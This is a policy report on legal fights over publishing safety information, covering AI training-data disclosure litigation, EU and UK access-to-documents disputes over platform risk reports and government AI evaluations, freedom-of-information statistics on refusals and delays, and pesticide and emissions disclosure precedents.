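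On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown that the law would expose any trade secrets (Weld, 2026, *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*), and he criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*). A company that challenges a law before disclosing anything has to explain what it would lose without revealing the secret, which xAI failed to do.

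The order was only a partial victory for California. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. He also applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

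xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked for strict scrutiny, while California wants the lenient test. On 22 July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported the state on behalf of 28 scholars and civil society groups as well as itself. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued in a separate brief that developers control what outsiders can learn about their models, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. When it does, the November climate decision will probably help California, because a list of datasets is closer to a record of past emissions than to a prediction. xAI's best point on property may be timing. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, but the governor signed it only in September 2024, so developers chose some of that data before they had any notice.

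No developer seems to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Developers have less reason to, since all three laws let them redact trade secrets. But Transformer reports fears that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten these laws too. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, expects California to win. He worries more about companies repeatedly asking judges to suspend such laws while models become more capable. Suspensions can be long. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 in November 2025, almost a year before it explained why the law was probably unconstitutional.

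### Federal preemption

Federal law could also override state disclosure duties. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. Congress can override a state law, as can an agency if Congress has given it that power, but an executive order cannot do so by itself.

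The Justice Department and xAI have since gone to court over Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). That law mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems, so even a federal victory might have little bearing on evaluation reports. A federal statute barring states from regulating frontier models would be a much greater threat, because it could end the state publication duties without replacing them with a federal one.

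### Amazon and the European advertising repository

European companies can also challenge a publication duty as a breach of their fundamental rights, but judges there weigh those rights against the law's purpose instead of first deciding whether the speech is commercial. Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to keep a public, searchable repository of the advertisements they show. The repository must include each advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached.

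In 2023 Amazon challenged the European Commission's decision to designate its online store a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. It argued that the public advertising repository the Act requires would reveal confidential information about advertising campaigns to competitors. That September the president of the General Court suspended the duty to make the repository public, although Amazon still had to compile it. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension. He accepted that Amazon's arguments were serious and that publication might do it irreparable harm before the case ended. But he found that a suspension could delay achieving the Act's aims for years, and he gave the public's interest in a safer online environment more weight than Amazon's financial interests.

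The General Court dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025. It accepted that the act's duties interfered with the company's freedom to do business, but found this justified because very large platforms, including shops, can spread illegal content and harm consumers. It also upheld the public repository despite the company's interest in confidentiality.

The vice-president's reasoning would help defend a duty to publish AI evaluations, since a score published years after a model's release is of little use to people deciding whether to rely on the model. But Amazon's repository contains facts about advertisements, and the EU's judges might look more critically at a duty to publish detailed test methods.

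### Drafting a duty that can survive a challenge

A legislature can give notice by applying the duty only to models released after a set date. AB 2013 would be easier to defend if it had done this. Notice has limits, though, because the justices in *Monsanto* also warned that a government cannot turn private property into public property simply by declaring it so.

Tying publication to market access helps the state answer both constitutional arguments. A developer that must publish results to sell a model gets access to the market in return, as Monsanto did, and the results describe a product customers can buy. Massachusetts lost despite such a link, so the results should also concern the product's dangers rather than how it is made. A duty to publish evaluations of models that a company uses only internally would be harder to defend, since nothing is for sale. The state could still cite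 the risk that an internal model escapes control or is stolen.

A short list of factual fields, such as the overall score and the number of questions, would make it harder for a company to claim that the duty is vague or demands its opinions. SB 53's "summaries" of risk assessments, by contrast, mix measurements with predictions. Legislators could put measurements and predictions in separate sections and state that each section remains in force if a court strikes down the other. California now has to argue before the trial judge that its disclosure rule for companies' own emissions can survive without the rule for their suppliers' emissions, and if that argument fails, the state will probably lose both rules.

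A list limited to facts would leave out the developer's reasons for deciding that a model was safe to release. Readers need those reasons too, but they are the part of a disclosure most open to a First Amendment challenge. Government testers could publish their own assessment instead, which would not force the company to say anything. The Ninth Circuit similarly suggested that the state could estimate suppliers' emissions itself.

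## Findings of ombudsmen and information commissioners

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to publish a yearly report on the risks of their services. In September 2023, a journalist asked the European Commission for the first such report from X (formerly Twitter). The resulting dispute, which lasted until May 2026, is the closest precedent so far for a request for an AI evaluation, because X had to assess its own product, send the full results to a regulator and publish them with redactions.

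### The request for X's risk report

Platforms must assess, among other things, whether their services spread illegal content or harm children. An independent auditor then checks whether they comply with the act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, a platform must publish its risk report within three months of the audit. It may remove confidential information but must justify the cuts to the Commission.

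X's report reached the Commission on 14 September 2023. Twelve days later Alexander Fanta of Follow the Money, an investigative news outlet, asked for a copy. The Commission refused on 8 November, citing X's commercial interests. In his appeal, online as *X's DSA risk assessment* (2023), Fanta compared the report to a health inspector's findings about a restaurant. He argued that people can't judge whether a service is safe without knowing what it does to protect them.

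The Commission should have answered the appeal by 30 November 2023 but took until 20 June 2024. In December it opened a formal investigation of X, based partly on the risk report. It then cited that investigation in its answer as a further reason for secrecy, which it could not have done if it had met the original deadline.

The June decision relied on a general presumption that release would do harm. Officials had read the report closely enough to open an investigation, but they never went through it to decide which passages they could release. Fanta complained in September 2024 to Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time. O'Reilly's staff read the report, and in November she told the Commission that the presumption was unreasonable. Twelve days later, on the last day the law allowed, X published a redacted version. Fanta replied that key parts were missing.

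On 3 November 2025, O'Reilly's successor, Teresa Anjinho, formally recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages X had removed, and give specific reasons for anything it still withheld. The Commission refused. On 7 May 2026, more than 31 months after Fanta's request, Anjinho closed the case with a finding of maladministration. The Commission still had not examined the report for release.

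### The Commission's arguments

The Commission's main legal argument was that the report belonged to its investigation file. The Digital Services Act lets the parties to an investigation see the file and binds the Commission to professional secrecy, so the Commission concluded that outsiders had no right to anything in the file. EU courts have accepted similar reasoning for files on mergers, state aid and fraud, but the laws in those fields do not require companies to publish the documents. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), Anjinho replied that X could not expect the whole report to stay secret when the act required its publication regardless of any investigation. Her answer is convincing for the risk report, but it would not help someone seeking, for example, internal emails that investigators had obtained from X.

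The Commission also said that releasing a report before the platform had published it would take away the platform's right to redact it. Anjinho pointed out that the access law already lets officials ask a company which passages are sensitive. X had published its own redacted version more than a year earlier, so the argument could at most justify the original refusal.

The Commission also argued that if a company did not respond to such a consultation, officials would have to judge highly sensitive material themselves and might face a lawsuit. Anjinho answered that by this reasoning the Commission could never release a document written by an outsider, because any outsider might fail to respond. Officials also have to reach their own view when the company does respond. The risk of a lawsuit is real, but the Commission has since set out a procedure for judging such material in its August 2026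 rules for proceedings against AI developers.

The Commission's weakest argument was that people who want to check a platform's compliance have only a private interest, like a defendant's interest in seeing the evidence, but a year earlier it had acknowledged a "prominent public interest" behind the act's transparency rules. Anjinho replied that large platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which concern society as a whole. She added that timely information about such risks was more important because AI tools were developing fast.

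The Commission also warned that platforms would cooperate less if it released their reports. Anjinho thought this unlikely because the law obliges them to cooperate and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

The Commission also argued that public reaction might disturb the auditors. Anjinho noted that the Commission had itself published details of its investigation during the audit, and the Commission later dropped the argument.

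### Who checked the redactions

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it checks platforms' redactions and the reasons given for them, and that it had not contested X's redactions. It did not share its assessment, so nobody could review it. Fanta argued that if the Commission always refuses to release risk reports, the public cannot challenge what platforms remove. A law on AI evaluations would have the same weakness if it let an official read the full report but did not require the official to publish a decision on the redactions.

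The Commission's newer internal rules on access to documents let it apply the presumption to documents in any procedure under the Digital Services Act. Two lawsuits against those rules, one from the environmental law group ClientEarth, were pending in the General Court when Anjinho made her recommendation. AsktheEU's *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment* (2024) shows that the Commission also refused to release the 2023 risk report on Wikipedia, which a charity runs.

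Someone who asked the AI Office for a developer's full model report would have a weaker case than Fanta had. Neither the AI Act nor its code of practice requires the developer to publish that report, so Anjinho's best argument would not apply, and the Commission could cite the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Legislators could fix this by requiring publication of a redacted version and stating that no general presumption of confidentiality applies to the full one.

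### Documents about the AI Act and Thorn

The Commission has released more in other cases. In April 2023 a nongovernmental organisation asked for the trade department's correspondence about the proposed AI Act. It received no reply until it complained to the Ombudsman that August. The Commission then found 14 documents and released ten in full or with only personal data removed. It withheld all or part of the other four, arguing that countries negotiating digital trade agreements with the EU could use the withheld material to their advantage.

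The organisation complained again in February 2024. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, officials told her staff at a meeting that they had decided to release more. The organisation got wider access to all four documents in September and was broadly satisfied.

The inquiry may not have caused this change. The Commission attributed it to the passage of time, since some of the trade negotiations had ended. The organisation had wanted the public to learn whether trade concerns were affecting the EU's lawmaking, but by September the AI Act had passed. A 17-month delay in releasing an AI evaluation could mean that the results came out after the developer had replaced the model.

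In the second case, the Commission refused to change its decision at all. Thorn, which describes itself as a nongovernmental organisation, sells software for detecting child sexual abuse material. It corresponded with the Commission while officials were drafting a law that would require messaging services to look for such material. A journalist asked for the correspondence in June 2022. The Commission released some documents but withheld all or part of three policy papers and the minutes of a meeting, to protect Thorn's commercial interests.

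The Ombudsman's staff read these four documents and found much of the withheld text general or already published by Thorn. In December 2023 O'Reilly recommended that the Commission release far more, if not everything. During the inquiry, national authorities that had also been in touch with Thorn gave the journalist the same documents under their own access laws. The Commission still refused, saying that release could harm Thorn's competitive position and that Thorn had provided its expertise without meaning to influence the draft law. O'Reilly called the second claim "far removed from reality" in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2024).

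The journalist succeeded because more than one public body held the documents. Having several holders could also help with AI evaluations, since a developer may send similar material to the AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and an American state. A requester can ask each one and needs only one to agree, although the American state laws completely exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk.

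On 9 November 2026 Anjinho found maladministration in another Commission refusal, described in the European Ombudsman's *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application* (2026). A month earlier she had called for an overhaul of the 2001 access law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law* (2026).

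### Binding decisions in Britain

The Department for Work and Pensions refused to release a list of the AI tools it planned to enter in the British government's public register of algorithms, relying on an exemption for information that a body intends to publish later. In September 2025, the Information Commissioner rejected this argument and ordered the department to release the list within 30 days, apart from entries already public (ICO, 2025). A British public body that ignores such an order risks punishment for contempt of court.

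On 8 June 2026 the Information Commissioner let the Home Office withhold its evaluation of AI tools it had piloted on asylum applications. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) gives two grounds for the decision. Section 35 covers information about the formulation of government policy, and section 41 covers information that others gave the department in confidence.

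Neither ground concerns national security or trade secrets, so officials could still withhold an evaluation if legislators narrowed only the exemptions for those two interests. Section 35 has a public-interest override, but it is a class exemption, so the Home Office did not have to show that release would do harm. Officials have good reason to keep their discussions private while they are still deciding whether to adopt a tool, but much less reason to withhold test results, particularly once caseworkers use the tool on real applications.

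The Home Office's published *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) summarises tests of one tool that condenses interview transcripts and another that searches for information about applicants' home countries. These are probably the pilots in the request. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, says the evaluations found that 9% of the interview summaries were too flawed to use and that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the results. The group wants the government to suspend both tools. A full evaluation might show how serious the flaws were and whether they affected some applicants more than others.

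A case about the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suggests that the commissioner can also be too ready to accept secrecy. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, asked about HMRC's use of language models such as ChatGPT in checking claims. HMRC first said that it held relevant information but would not release it. After Elsbury complained to the commissioner, HMRC instead refused to confirm or deny that it held any, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). The commissioner accepted this refusal.

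Elsbury appealed and represented himself at a video hearing that the commissioner did not attend. In August 2025 the First-tier Tribunal allowed the appeal and replaced the commissioner's decision (*Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, 2025). It took Elsbury 20 months to win the dispute over whether HMRC had to confirm that the information existed, although HMRC had already told him that it did.

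### Requests to the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release, so people are likely to request its files. No request for its evaluation results appears to have led to a published decision by the commissioner or a tribunal, though some requests may never have become public. In September 2024 someone made a less sensitive request to DSIT, the science and technology department that then ran the institute, asking how the institute had chosen the guests for a conference in San Francisco and what the event would cost. DSIT's *Response* (2024) released part of the information a week later.

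Ministers are more guarded about testing. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government could at least confirm access that a developer has already announced, since secrecy then protects little.

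Several exemptions would probably apply to a requested test report. The developer's own documents might be confidential under section 41. That section would fit the scores less well because the institute's own staff produced them, but officials could withhold them to protect commercial interests or national security.

Two recent decisions about the science department suggest how the commissioner might respond. The first, in November 2025, concerned the department's refusal to release a report connected with the 2024 general election. The department released a version with national-security redactions during the investigation, and the commissioner rejected the complaint about the material still withheld (ICO, 2025). A month later, he let the department withhold details of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment, partly on commercial grounds (ICO, 2025).

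Another case concerned reports by a Home Office analysis unit. The commissioner conceded only that the names of some reports were not exempt. He maintained that the contents would reveal "the full extent and capability" of the unit's work, according to a ruling on Open Court Data. The institute could make the same argument about its testing methods, but an overall score reveals much less about them.

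The institute also has a practical reason for caution. It cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. If a developer stopped cooperating because the institute had released its results, both the government and the public would lose future tests. A legal duty on developers to submit their models would largely remove this argument, just as X's duty to cooperate weakened the Commission's.

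Even Parliament has had difficulty getting a meeting with the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for one in July 2026 for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In September, the committee's chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

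### Ministerial vetoes

Under section 53 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act, a cabinet minister or the attorney general can overrule some orders to release information by signing a certificate within 20 working days. The certificate states that the department did not break the law by withholding the information, and the order then has no effect. The minister must put the certificate before Parliament and normally give the requester reasons. A national security certificate serves as proof that an exemption applies, whereas this veto overrides a decision already made against the government.

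The veto exists because weighing the public interest is partly a political judgment, for which ministers answer to Parliament. But it also lets the government make the final decision on whether to release its own information. In 2012 the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, vetoed the release of an official risk assessment of the government's health service reforms. He argued that civil servants would write less frankly about risks if they expected publication. A minister could make the same argument about a critical evaluation of an AI model. Since the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office (AI Security Institute), its own minister could sign the veto certificate.

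The Supreme Court restricted the ministerial veto in *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015). Rob Evans, a *Guardian* journalist, had asked for letters that Prince Charles had written to government departments. A tribunal ordered their release after a full hearing, but the attorney general vetoed the order because he weighed the public interest differently. Five of the seven justices held the veto unlawful. Three of them reasoned that a minister cannot set aside a court's decision merely because he disagrees with it. A veto is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge if ministers use it on the commissioner's decision, before a tribunal has heard the evidence.

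In New Zealand, an ombudsman's recommendation to release information becomes binding after 20 working days unless the cabinet formally overrides it. Until 1987 a single minister could override a recommendation, and ministers did so several times. Under a similar rule, the Commission would have had to make a public, collective decision to keep X's report secret and could not have simply ignored the recommendation.

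### Persuasion and orders compared

Outside scrutiny has led to some releases in both systems. The Commission gave wider access to the AI Act documents during the Ombudsman's inquiry, and the British science department released its redacted report during the commissioner's inquiry. In another inquiry, the Commission granted partial access to 14 documents in March 2026 after long delays, and the complainant did not contest the remaining redactions. A body that expects an outsider to read a document has reason to check whether it can defend each redaction.

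The power to issue binding orders matters most when a public body resists disclosure. The Commission could reject the Ombudsman's findings on X and Thorn and risk little more than bad publicity, while the Department for Work and Pensions faced possible contempt proceedings. But an information commissioner can order only what the statute requires. The British commissioner had binding powers but let the Home Office keep its whole evaluation secret, while two ombudsmen without such powers insisted that the Commission examine each document. An EU information commissioner would have helped Fanta, since the access law normally requires individual examination, but would do less for someone seeking an evaluation that falls under a broad class exemption.

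The X case is the best guide to future refusals, because the Commission applied a policy to a class of documents and has since written that policy into its rules. The Thorn and AI Act cases depended more on the contents of a few papers. British decisions also depend on the facts of each request, and neither the commissioner's decisions nor the First-tier Tribunal's bind later tribunals. These disputes are too few to show how often public bodies accept recommendations. None involved a document that might help someone build a weapon, so they are better evidence about commercial and confidentiality claims than about security claims.

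Requesters in the EU can also lose the chance to sue if they first go to the Ombudsman, who can only recommend disclosure. They have about two months to challenge a refusal in court, and a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend the deadline. Fanta complained three months after the Commission's final refusal, when it was already too late to sue. Even a requester who complains at once would usually have to decide whether to sue before learning the Ombudsman's view.

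## Statistics on refusals, appeals and delay

In the year to September 2025, national security (Exemption 1) made up 0.21% of the exemptions that US federal agencies cited, and commercial secrecy (Exemption 4) made up 0.68%, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Disputes like the one over the White House framework are therefore a very small part of the work of FOIA offices, which received a record 1.7 million requests that year. Someone requesting an AI evaluation would meet these exemptions far more often than the average requester, since most requests concern neither security nor business.

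### How often officials claim secrecy

The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of the American requests, many of them probably from people who wanted their own immigration files. The European Commission received 6,434 requests in 2025, and a much larger share of them concerned policy and companies. The table compares the American figures with those in the Commission's *The application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), each as a share of all the exemptions cited.

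| Ground | US agencies, fiscal 2025 | Commission, first reply, 2025 | Commission, after review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 61.1% | 54.6% | 42.8% |
| Security, defence and foreign relations | 0.2% | 13.7% | 8.1% |
| Commercial interests | 0.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| Investigations | 0.7% | 8.0% | 21.5% |

The American security figure is a minimum because it excludes Exemption 3, which made up another 7.1%. That exemption covers intelligence sources as well as records such as tax and visa files, and the summary does not give separate figures for each.

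The Commission relies on investigations as a ground for refusal much more after a review than in its first reply. It can add this ground at the review stage, as it did with X's risk report. The increase may also be because people are more likely to challenge refusals based on investigations.

American agencies released something in 94% of the cases where they checked records against the exemptions. In four out of five of those cases they released only part of the records, withholding anything from a single name to nearly every page. Of all the requests they processed, 30% ended because the agency had no records, and a request for an evaluation that only the developer holds would end the same way.

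These figures cannot show whether agencies withheld more business information after the Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 in 2019, and no study seems to isolate the effect. Agencies processed 878,000 requests in fiscal 2019 and 1.64 million in 2025. If total exemption claims grew at the same rate while Exemption 4 claims stayed constant, Exemption 4's share would have fallen by almost half. A useful study would have to compare similar requests to the same agency before and after the ruling.

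British departments refuse more often than American ones. In the spring of 2025, central government bodies granted 37% of requests in full and withheld everything in 35%, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025). The science department, which used to house the AI Security Institute, had a withholding rate of 47.3% in 2025, up from 31.7% a year earlier, according to Guido Fawkes' *Right to Know Whitehall Becomes Even More Secretive Under Labour* (2026), a post on a partisan blog that reproduces official data. Across government, use of section 35, the policy exemption under which the Home Office withheld its asylum evaluation, rose by 46%. These figures do not separate security and commercial refusals from the rest.

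### How often a review changes the answer

Officials often reverse a refusal, at least in part, when the requester asks for a review. *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that 28% of internal reviews in British central government did so in 2025. Rosenbaum, who trains people to make requests, argues that officials withhold when in doubt because they fear trouble if they release too much but get little blame for a refusal that a colleague later reverses.

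The Commission gave wider access to 66% of the documents it reviewed in 2025, including full access to 19.5%. The European Parliament's *Public access to documents* (2026), a resolution adopted in March, reports that 51% of reviews ended in full or partial access in 2022, 85% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. Members of the Parliament concluded that the Commission does not assess requests thoroughly the first time, but that probably explains only part of these results. Only about one request in nine goes to review, and those requesters may have the best cases. Some documents also become less sensitive while people wait. And because the Commission counts documents, a single request for hundreds of them can change the yearly figure substantially.

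American agencies decided 23,108 internal appeals in fiscal 2025, but the Justice Department's summary omits how many succeeded. Very few appeals against security claims probably did. Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, estimated from five years of data that the National Security Agency gave way on appeal in about 0.2% of cases where it had cited Exemption 1, and the CIA in about 0.7%. Those rates are not comparable with the British 28%, because their denominators include refusals that nobody appealed.

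EU institutions also accept most of what an outside reviewer proposes. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts their overall acceptance rate at 72% for cases closed in 2024. They accepted 89% of her office's proposed solutions, which come early in an inquiry, and 78% of its suggestions for improvement. The report gives no separate rate for formal recommendations, the step she took against the Commission over X's report. That rate must be below 72%, because the overall rate combines all three kinds of proposal and the other two rates are higher. The figures cover every kind of complaint, not just access to documents, and count a promise to improve as a success even if the complainant received nothing.

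The Commission points out that the Ombudsman found maladministration in "eight cases only" of the 104 access complaints against it that she closed in 2025. But the other 96 do not all vindicate the Commission, because an inquiry can also end without a finding of maladministration when the institution releases the document.

In 2025, the General Court gave six judgments on access to Commission documents and annulled the refusal at least partly in five. Six cases are too few for a reliable success rate. In its account of the main legal points, the Commission mentions foreign relations, commercial interests and decision-making, but not public security.

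### How American judges treat security refusals

Perlin's study is the most detailed on how judges review Exemption 1 claims. It covers federal rulings made after President Obama's 2009 order on classification, including every relevant one Perlin found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. Perlin counted each set of records in a ruling as a separate decision, for a total of 106. Without looking at who had won, Perlin scored the agency's sworn statement and Vaughn index from 0 to 3 according to how specifically they explained the harm. Ten Yale students who scored a sample of the statements gave the same average scores as Perlin.

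Judges upheld the agency in 84 of the 106 decisions and ruled against it in five. In the other 17 they asked for more information or left the matter open. The agency won 16 of 21 cases (76%) when its explanation was clearly inadequate, for example because it only repeated the wording of the executive order, and 35 of 41 (85%) when its explanation was clearly adequate. The difference was not statistically significant, even after Perlin controlled for the classification level, whether the judge had read the records, and which party's president had appointed the judge.

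Perlin concludes that most courts "simply rubberstamp" security claims. The 76% figure supports this, since a judge who finds an explanation too thin can ask for a better one with little effort. The statistical test is weaker evidence because the sample had only 21 poor explanations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Agencies may still gain something by explaining themselves well. Perlin also left out cases in which the government voluntarily released more records, so requesters who sue do better than these numbers suggest.

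An earlier study by Susan Nevelow Mart and Tom Ginsburg, which Perlin cites, found that requesters won at least partly in only six of 163 trial-court decisions on Exemption 1 in Washington between 1974 and 2012.

Judges defer to agencies in other FOIA cases too. Paul Verkuil found in 2002 that courts upheld 90% of FOIA refusals, and 89% when he left out the Exemption 1 cases. Courts uphold only 60% to 70% of other kinds of agency decisions, although judges must usually defer to those decisions but review FOIA refusals afresh. Kwoka (2013), in *Deferring to Secrecy*, attributes the gap partly to judges who openly defer to an agency's statements, and partly to procedures that favour the government in every case. For instance, judges seldom let requesters question officials or demand other evidence, and the two sides often argue about whether the Vaughn index is detailed enough instead of whether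 the exemption applies. Kwoka considers the procedures more harmful because they hide the deference.

A high success rate could also mean that agencies are usually right. None of these studies could test that, because the researchers had not seen the withheld records. In one lawsuit, a closer check led an agency to release more records. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked for records about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the Defense Department withheld many of them. The court eventually appointed an expert, which courts rarely do, to read a sample of the 14,000 pages. The department then reconsidered and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. Neither its sworn statements nor its index had revealed that it was withholding published news.

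### How long requesters wait

At the end of fiscal 2025, 339,671 US freedom-of-information requests were past their legal deadline, a record and 27% more than a year earlier. The backlog of internal appeals more than doubled, to 11,652. Agencies took an average of 49 days to process simple requests, and a quarter of complex ones took more than 100 days. These processing times understate the wait because they cover only completed requests. Adam Marshall, a lawyer for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* that the Education Department averaged 171 days for a simple request.

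Requests rose by 14% in a year while the number of staff fell. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that 25 large departments and agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *FOIA Deserves Sincerity, Not More Bullshit*, Kevin Bell quotes the White House budget office's defense of not replacing them: "we choose to hire ICE officers instead of FOIA processors." At the Defense Department, which would hold some of the most sensitive AI tests, the backlog grew by 42%, according to NOTUS.

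The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request for review. According to the European Parliament, the Commission missed the legal time limit in 85% of the cases examined, and in 60% by more than 60 working days. The regulation sets no penalty for missing the limit. British bodies are more punctual, answering 89% of requests in time in early 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), but requesters who appeal a prompt refusal still face a wait.

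Many requesters give up before the process ends, and reversal rates do not include them. Marshall says that many reporters no longer use FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. In fiscal 2017, agencies processed more than 800,000 requests, but requesters filed only 651 FOIA lawsuits.

### Model releases during a dispute

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, or one new top model every three months. Releases have not slowed since. A stricter count would include only new generations, such as Claude 4, which came out 14 months after Claude 3 was released in March 2024. The length of a dispute divided by each interval, rounded down, gives how many models or generations out of date an evaluation would be when the dispute ended.

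| Dispute | Length | New models, one every 3 months | New generations, one every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average simple US request plus average internal appeal | 5 to 7 months | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| HMRC's use of language models, to the tribunal's ruling | 20 months | 6 | 1 |
| X's risk report, to the Ombudsman's final decision | 31 months | 10 | 2 |
| AI lie detector, to the General Court's judgment | 37 months | 12 | 2 |
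| AI lie detector, to the final appeal | 58 months | 19 | 4 |
| Food stamp sales (*Argus Leader*), to the Supreme Court | About 8 years | 32 | 6 |

The range in the first row depends on whether agencies count calendar days or working days. The other rows are well-known disputes that both sides fought hard, so they are longer than usual. The Ombudsman's inquiries take five months on average, and only 4% last more than 18 months. Despite the long wait, none of the requesters in the well-known disputes got everything they had asked for.

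Even the fastest route in the table, which involves no lawsuit, would usually deliver the results after the developer had released a successor. An old evaluation still has some value, because researchers could use it to check whether the developer's predictions came true. A court victory can also make the next request quicker.

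## Disclosure laws in chemicals, medicines and transport

Disputes over access drag on partly because officials and judges consider each claim of secrecy from scratch. Several older laws specify in advance some safety information that companies cannot keep secret. Makers of pesticides and drugs fought those laws with many of the arguments that AI developers now use, so their experience is useful evidence of how a similar law for AI evaluations would turn out.

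### Emission data and pesticide studies

The US Clean Air Act has one of the simplest limits on trade-secret protection. Under section 114(c), a company can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect its trade secrets, but not its "emission data". Before 1970, the law treated everything a company reported in a federal pollution case as confidential. Since then, people living near a factory have been able to find out what it puts into the air, even if the figures would help a competitor.

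EPA made the clause workable by defining "emission data". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special rules governing certain information obtained under the Clean Air Act* (2014), the term includes whatever someone needs to work out the identity, amount, frequency and concentration of an emission. North Carolina DEQ (2009), the state's environment department, applies the same definition to requests under state law. EPA's *Disclosure of Emission Data Claimed as Confidential* (1991) lists classes of data that the agency would never treat as secret, so officials did not have to reconsider the same claim for every factory.

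The definition of emission data is much narrower for products not yet on the market. It covers only the information EPA needs to announce whether a source complies with a standard. If legislators copied this for AI, the public would learn whether a model that a developer uses only internally had passed its tests, but not its scores.

Greenhouse gas reporting exposed a drawback of a rule without exceptions. EPA (2011) decided in advance, category by category, which figures in companies' reports were confidential, but it left out the "inputs to emission equations", such as how much raw material a plant uses. Companies feared that rivals could use these inputs to calculate their output and costs. If the inputs were emission data, EPA could not have kept them confidential. Since 2014, companies have entered the most sensitive inputs into software that checks the calculation, and EPA does not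 keep them. A regulator that had to publish everything it held about AI tests might similarly decide not to collect the test questions.

The US pesticide law took much longer to have any effect. Safir and Davis (1982), in *Disclosure of Pesticide Safety Data*, explain that from 1947 the Department of Agriculture kept manufacturers' safety studies confidential. In 1972 Congress told EPA, which had taken over the job, to release the data within 30 days of registering a pesticide, except for trade secrets. But Congress did not define a trade secret. EPA thought the term covered formulas and manufacturing processes, while the manufacturers thought it covered safety studies too. Several judges sided with the manufacturers, and very little became public.

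In the mid-1970s, federal inspectors found fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the largest private pesticide-testing laboratory in the United States, and EPA later declared many of its tests invalid. According to a union federation and an environmental group, about 200 pesticides registered on the basis of its work were still in use in 1982, and outsiders could not yet read the studies.

Congress had tried to fix this in 1978. The new clause, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, gives the public access to all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide. It still protects manufacturing processes and the details of inert ingredients, but EPA can release even those if necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

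Manufacturers sued. By 1982 they had not persuaded any court that the clause was unconstitutional, but temporary injunctions and agreements with EPA had kept the studies secret. The manufacturers also proposed that people read company-written summaries in a public reading room. Unions and environmental groups replied that nobody could check a company's claims from its own summary, and EPA feared that the public would lose confidence in its decisions. The House of Representatives passed a weaker compromise in August 1982, but it never became law. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Monsanto* removed the main obstacle in 1984, six years after Congress passed the clause.

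California, New York and Illinois now give the public a summary that the company writes itself, roughly what the pesticide manufacturers offered in 1981.

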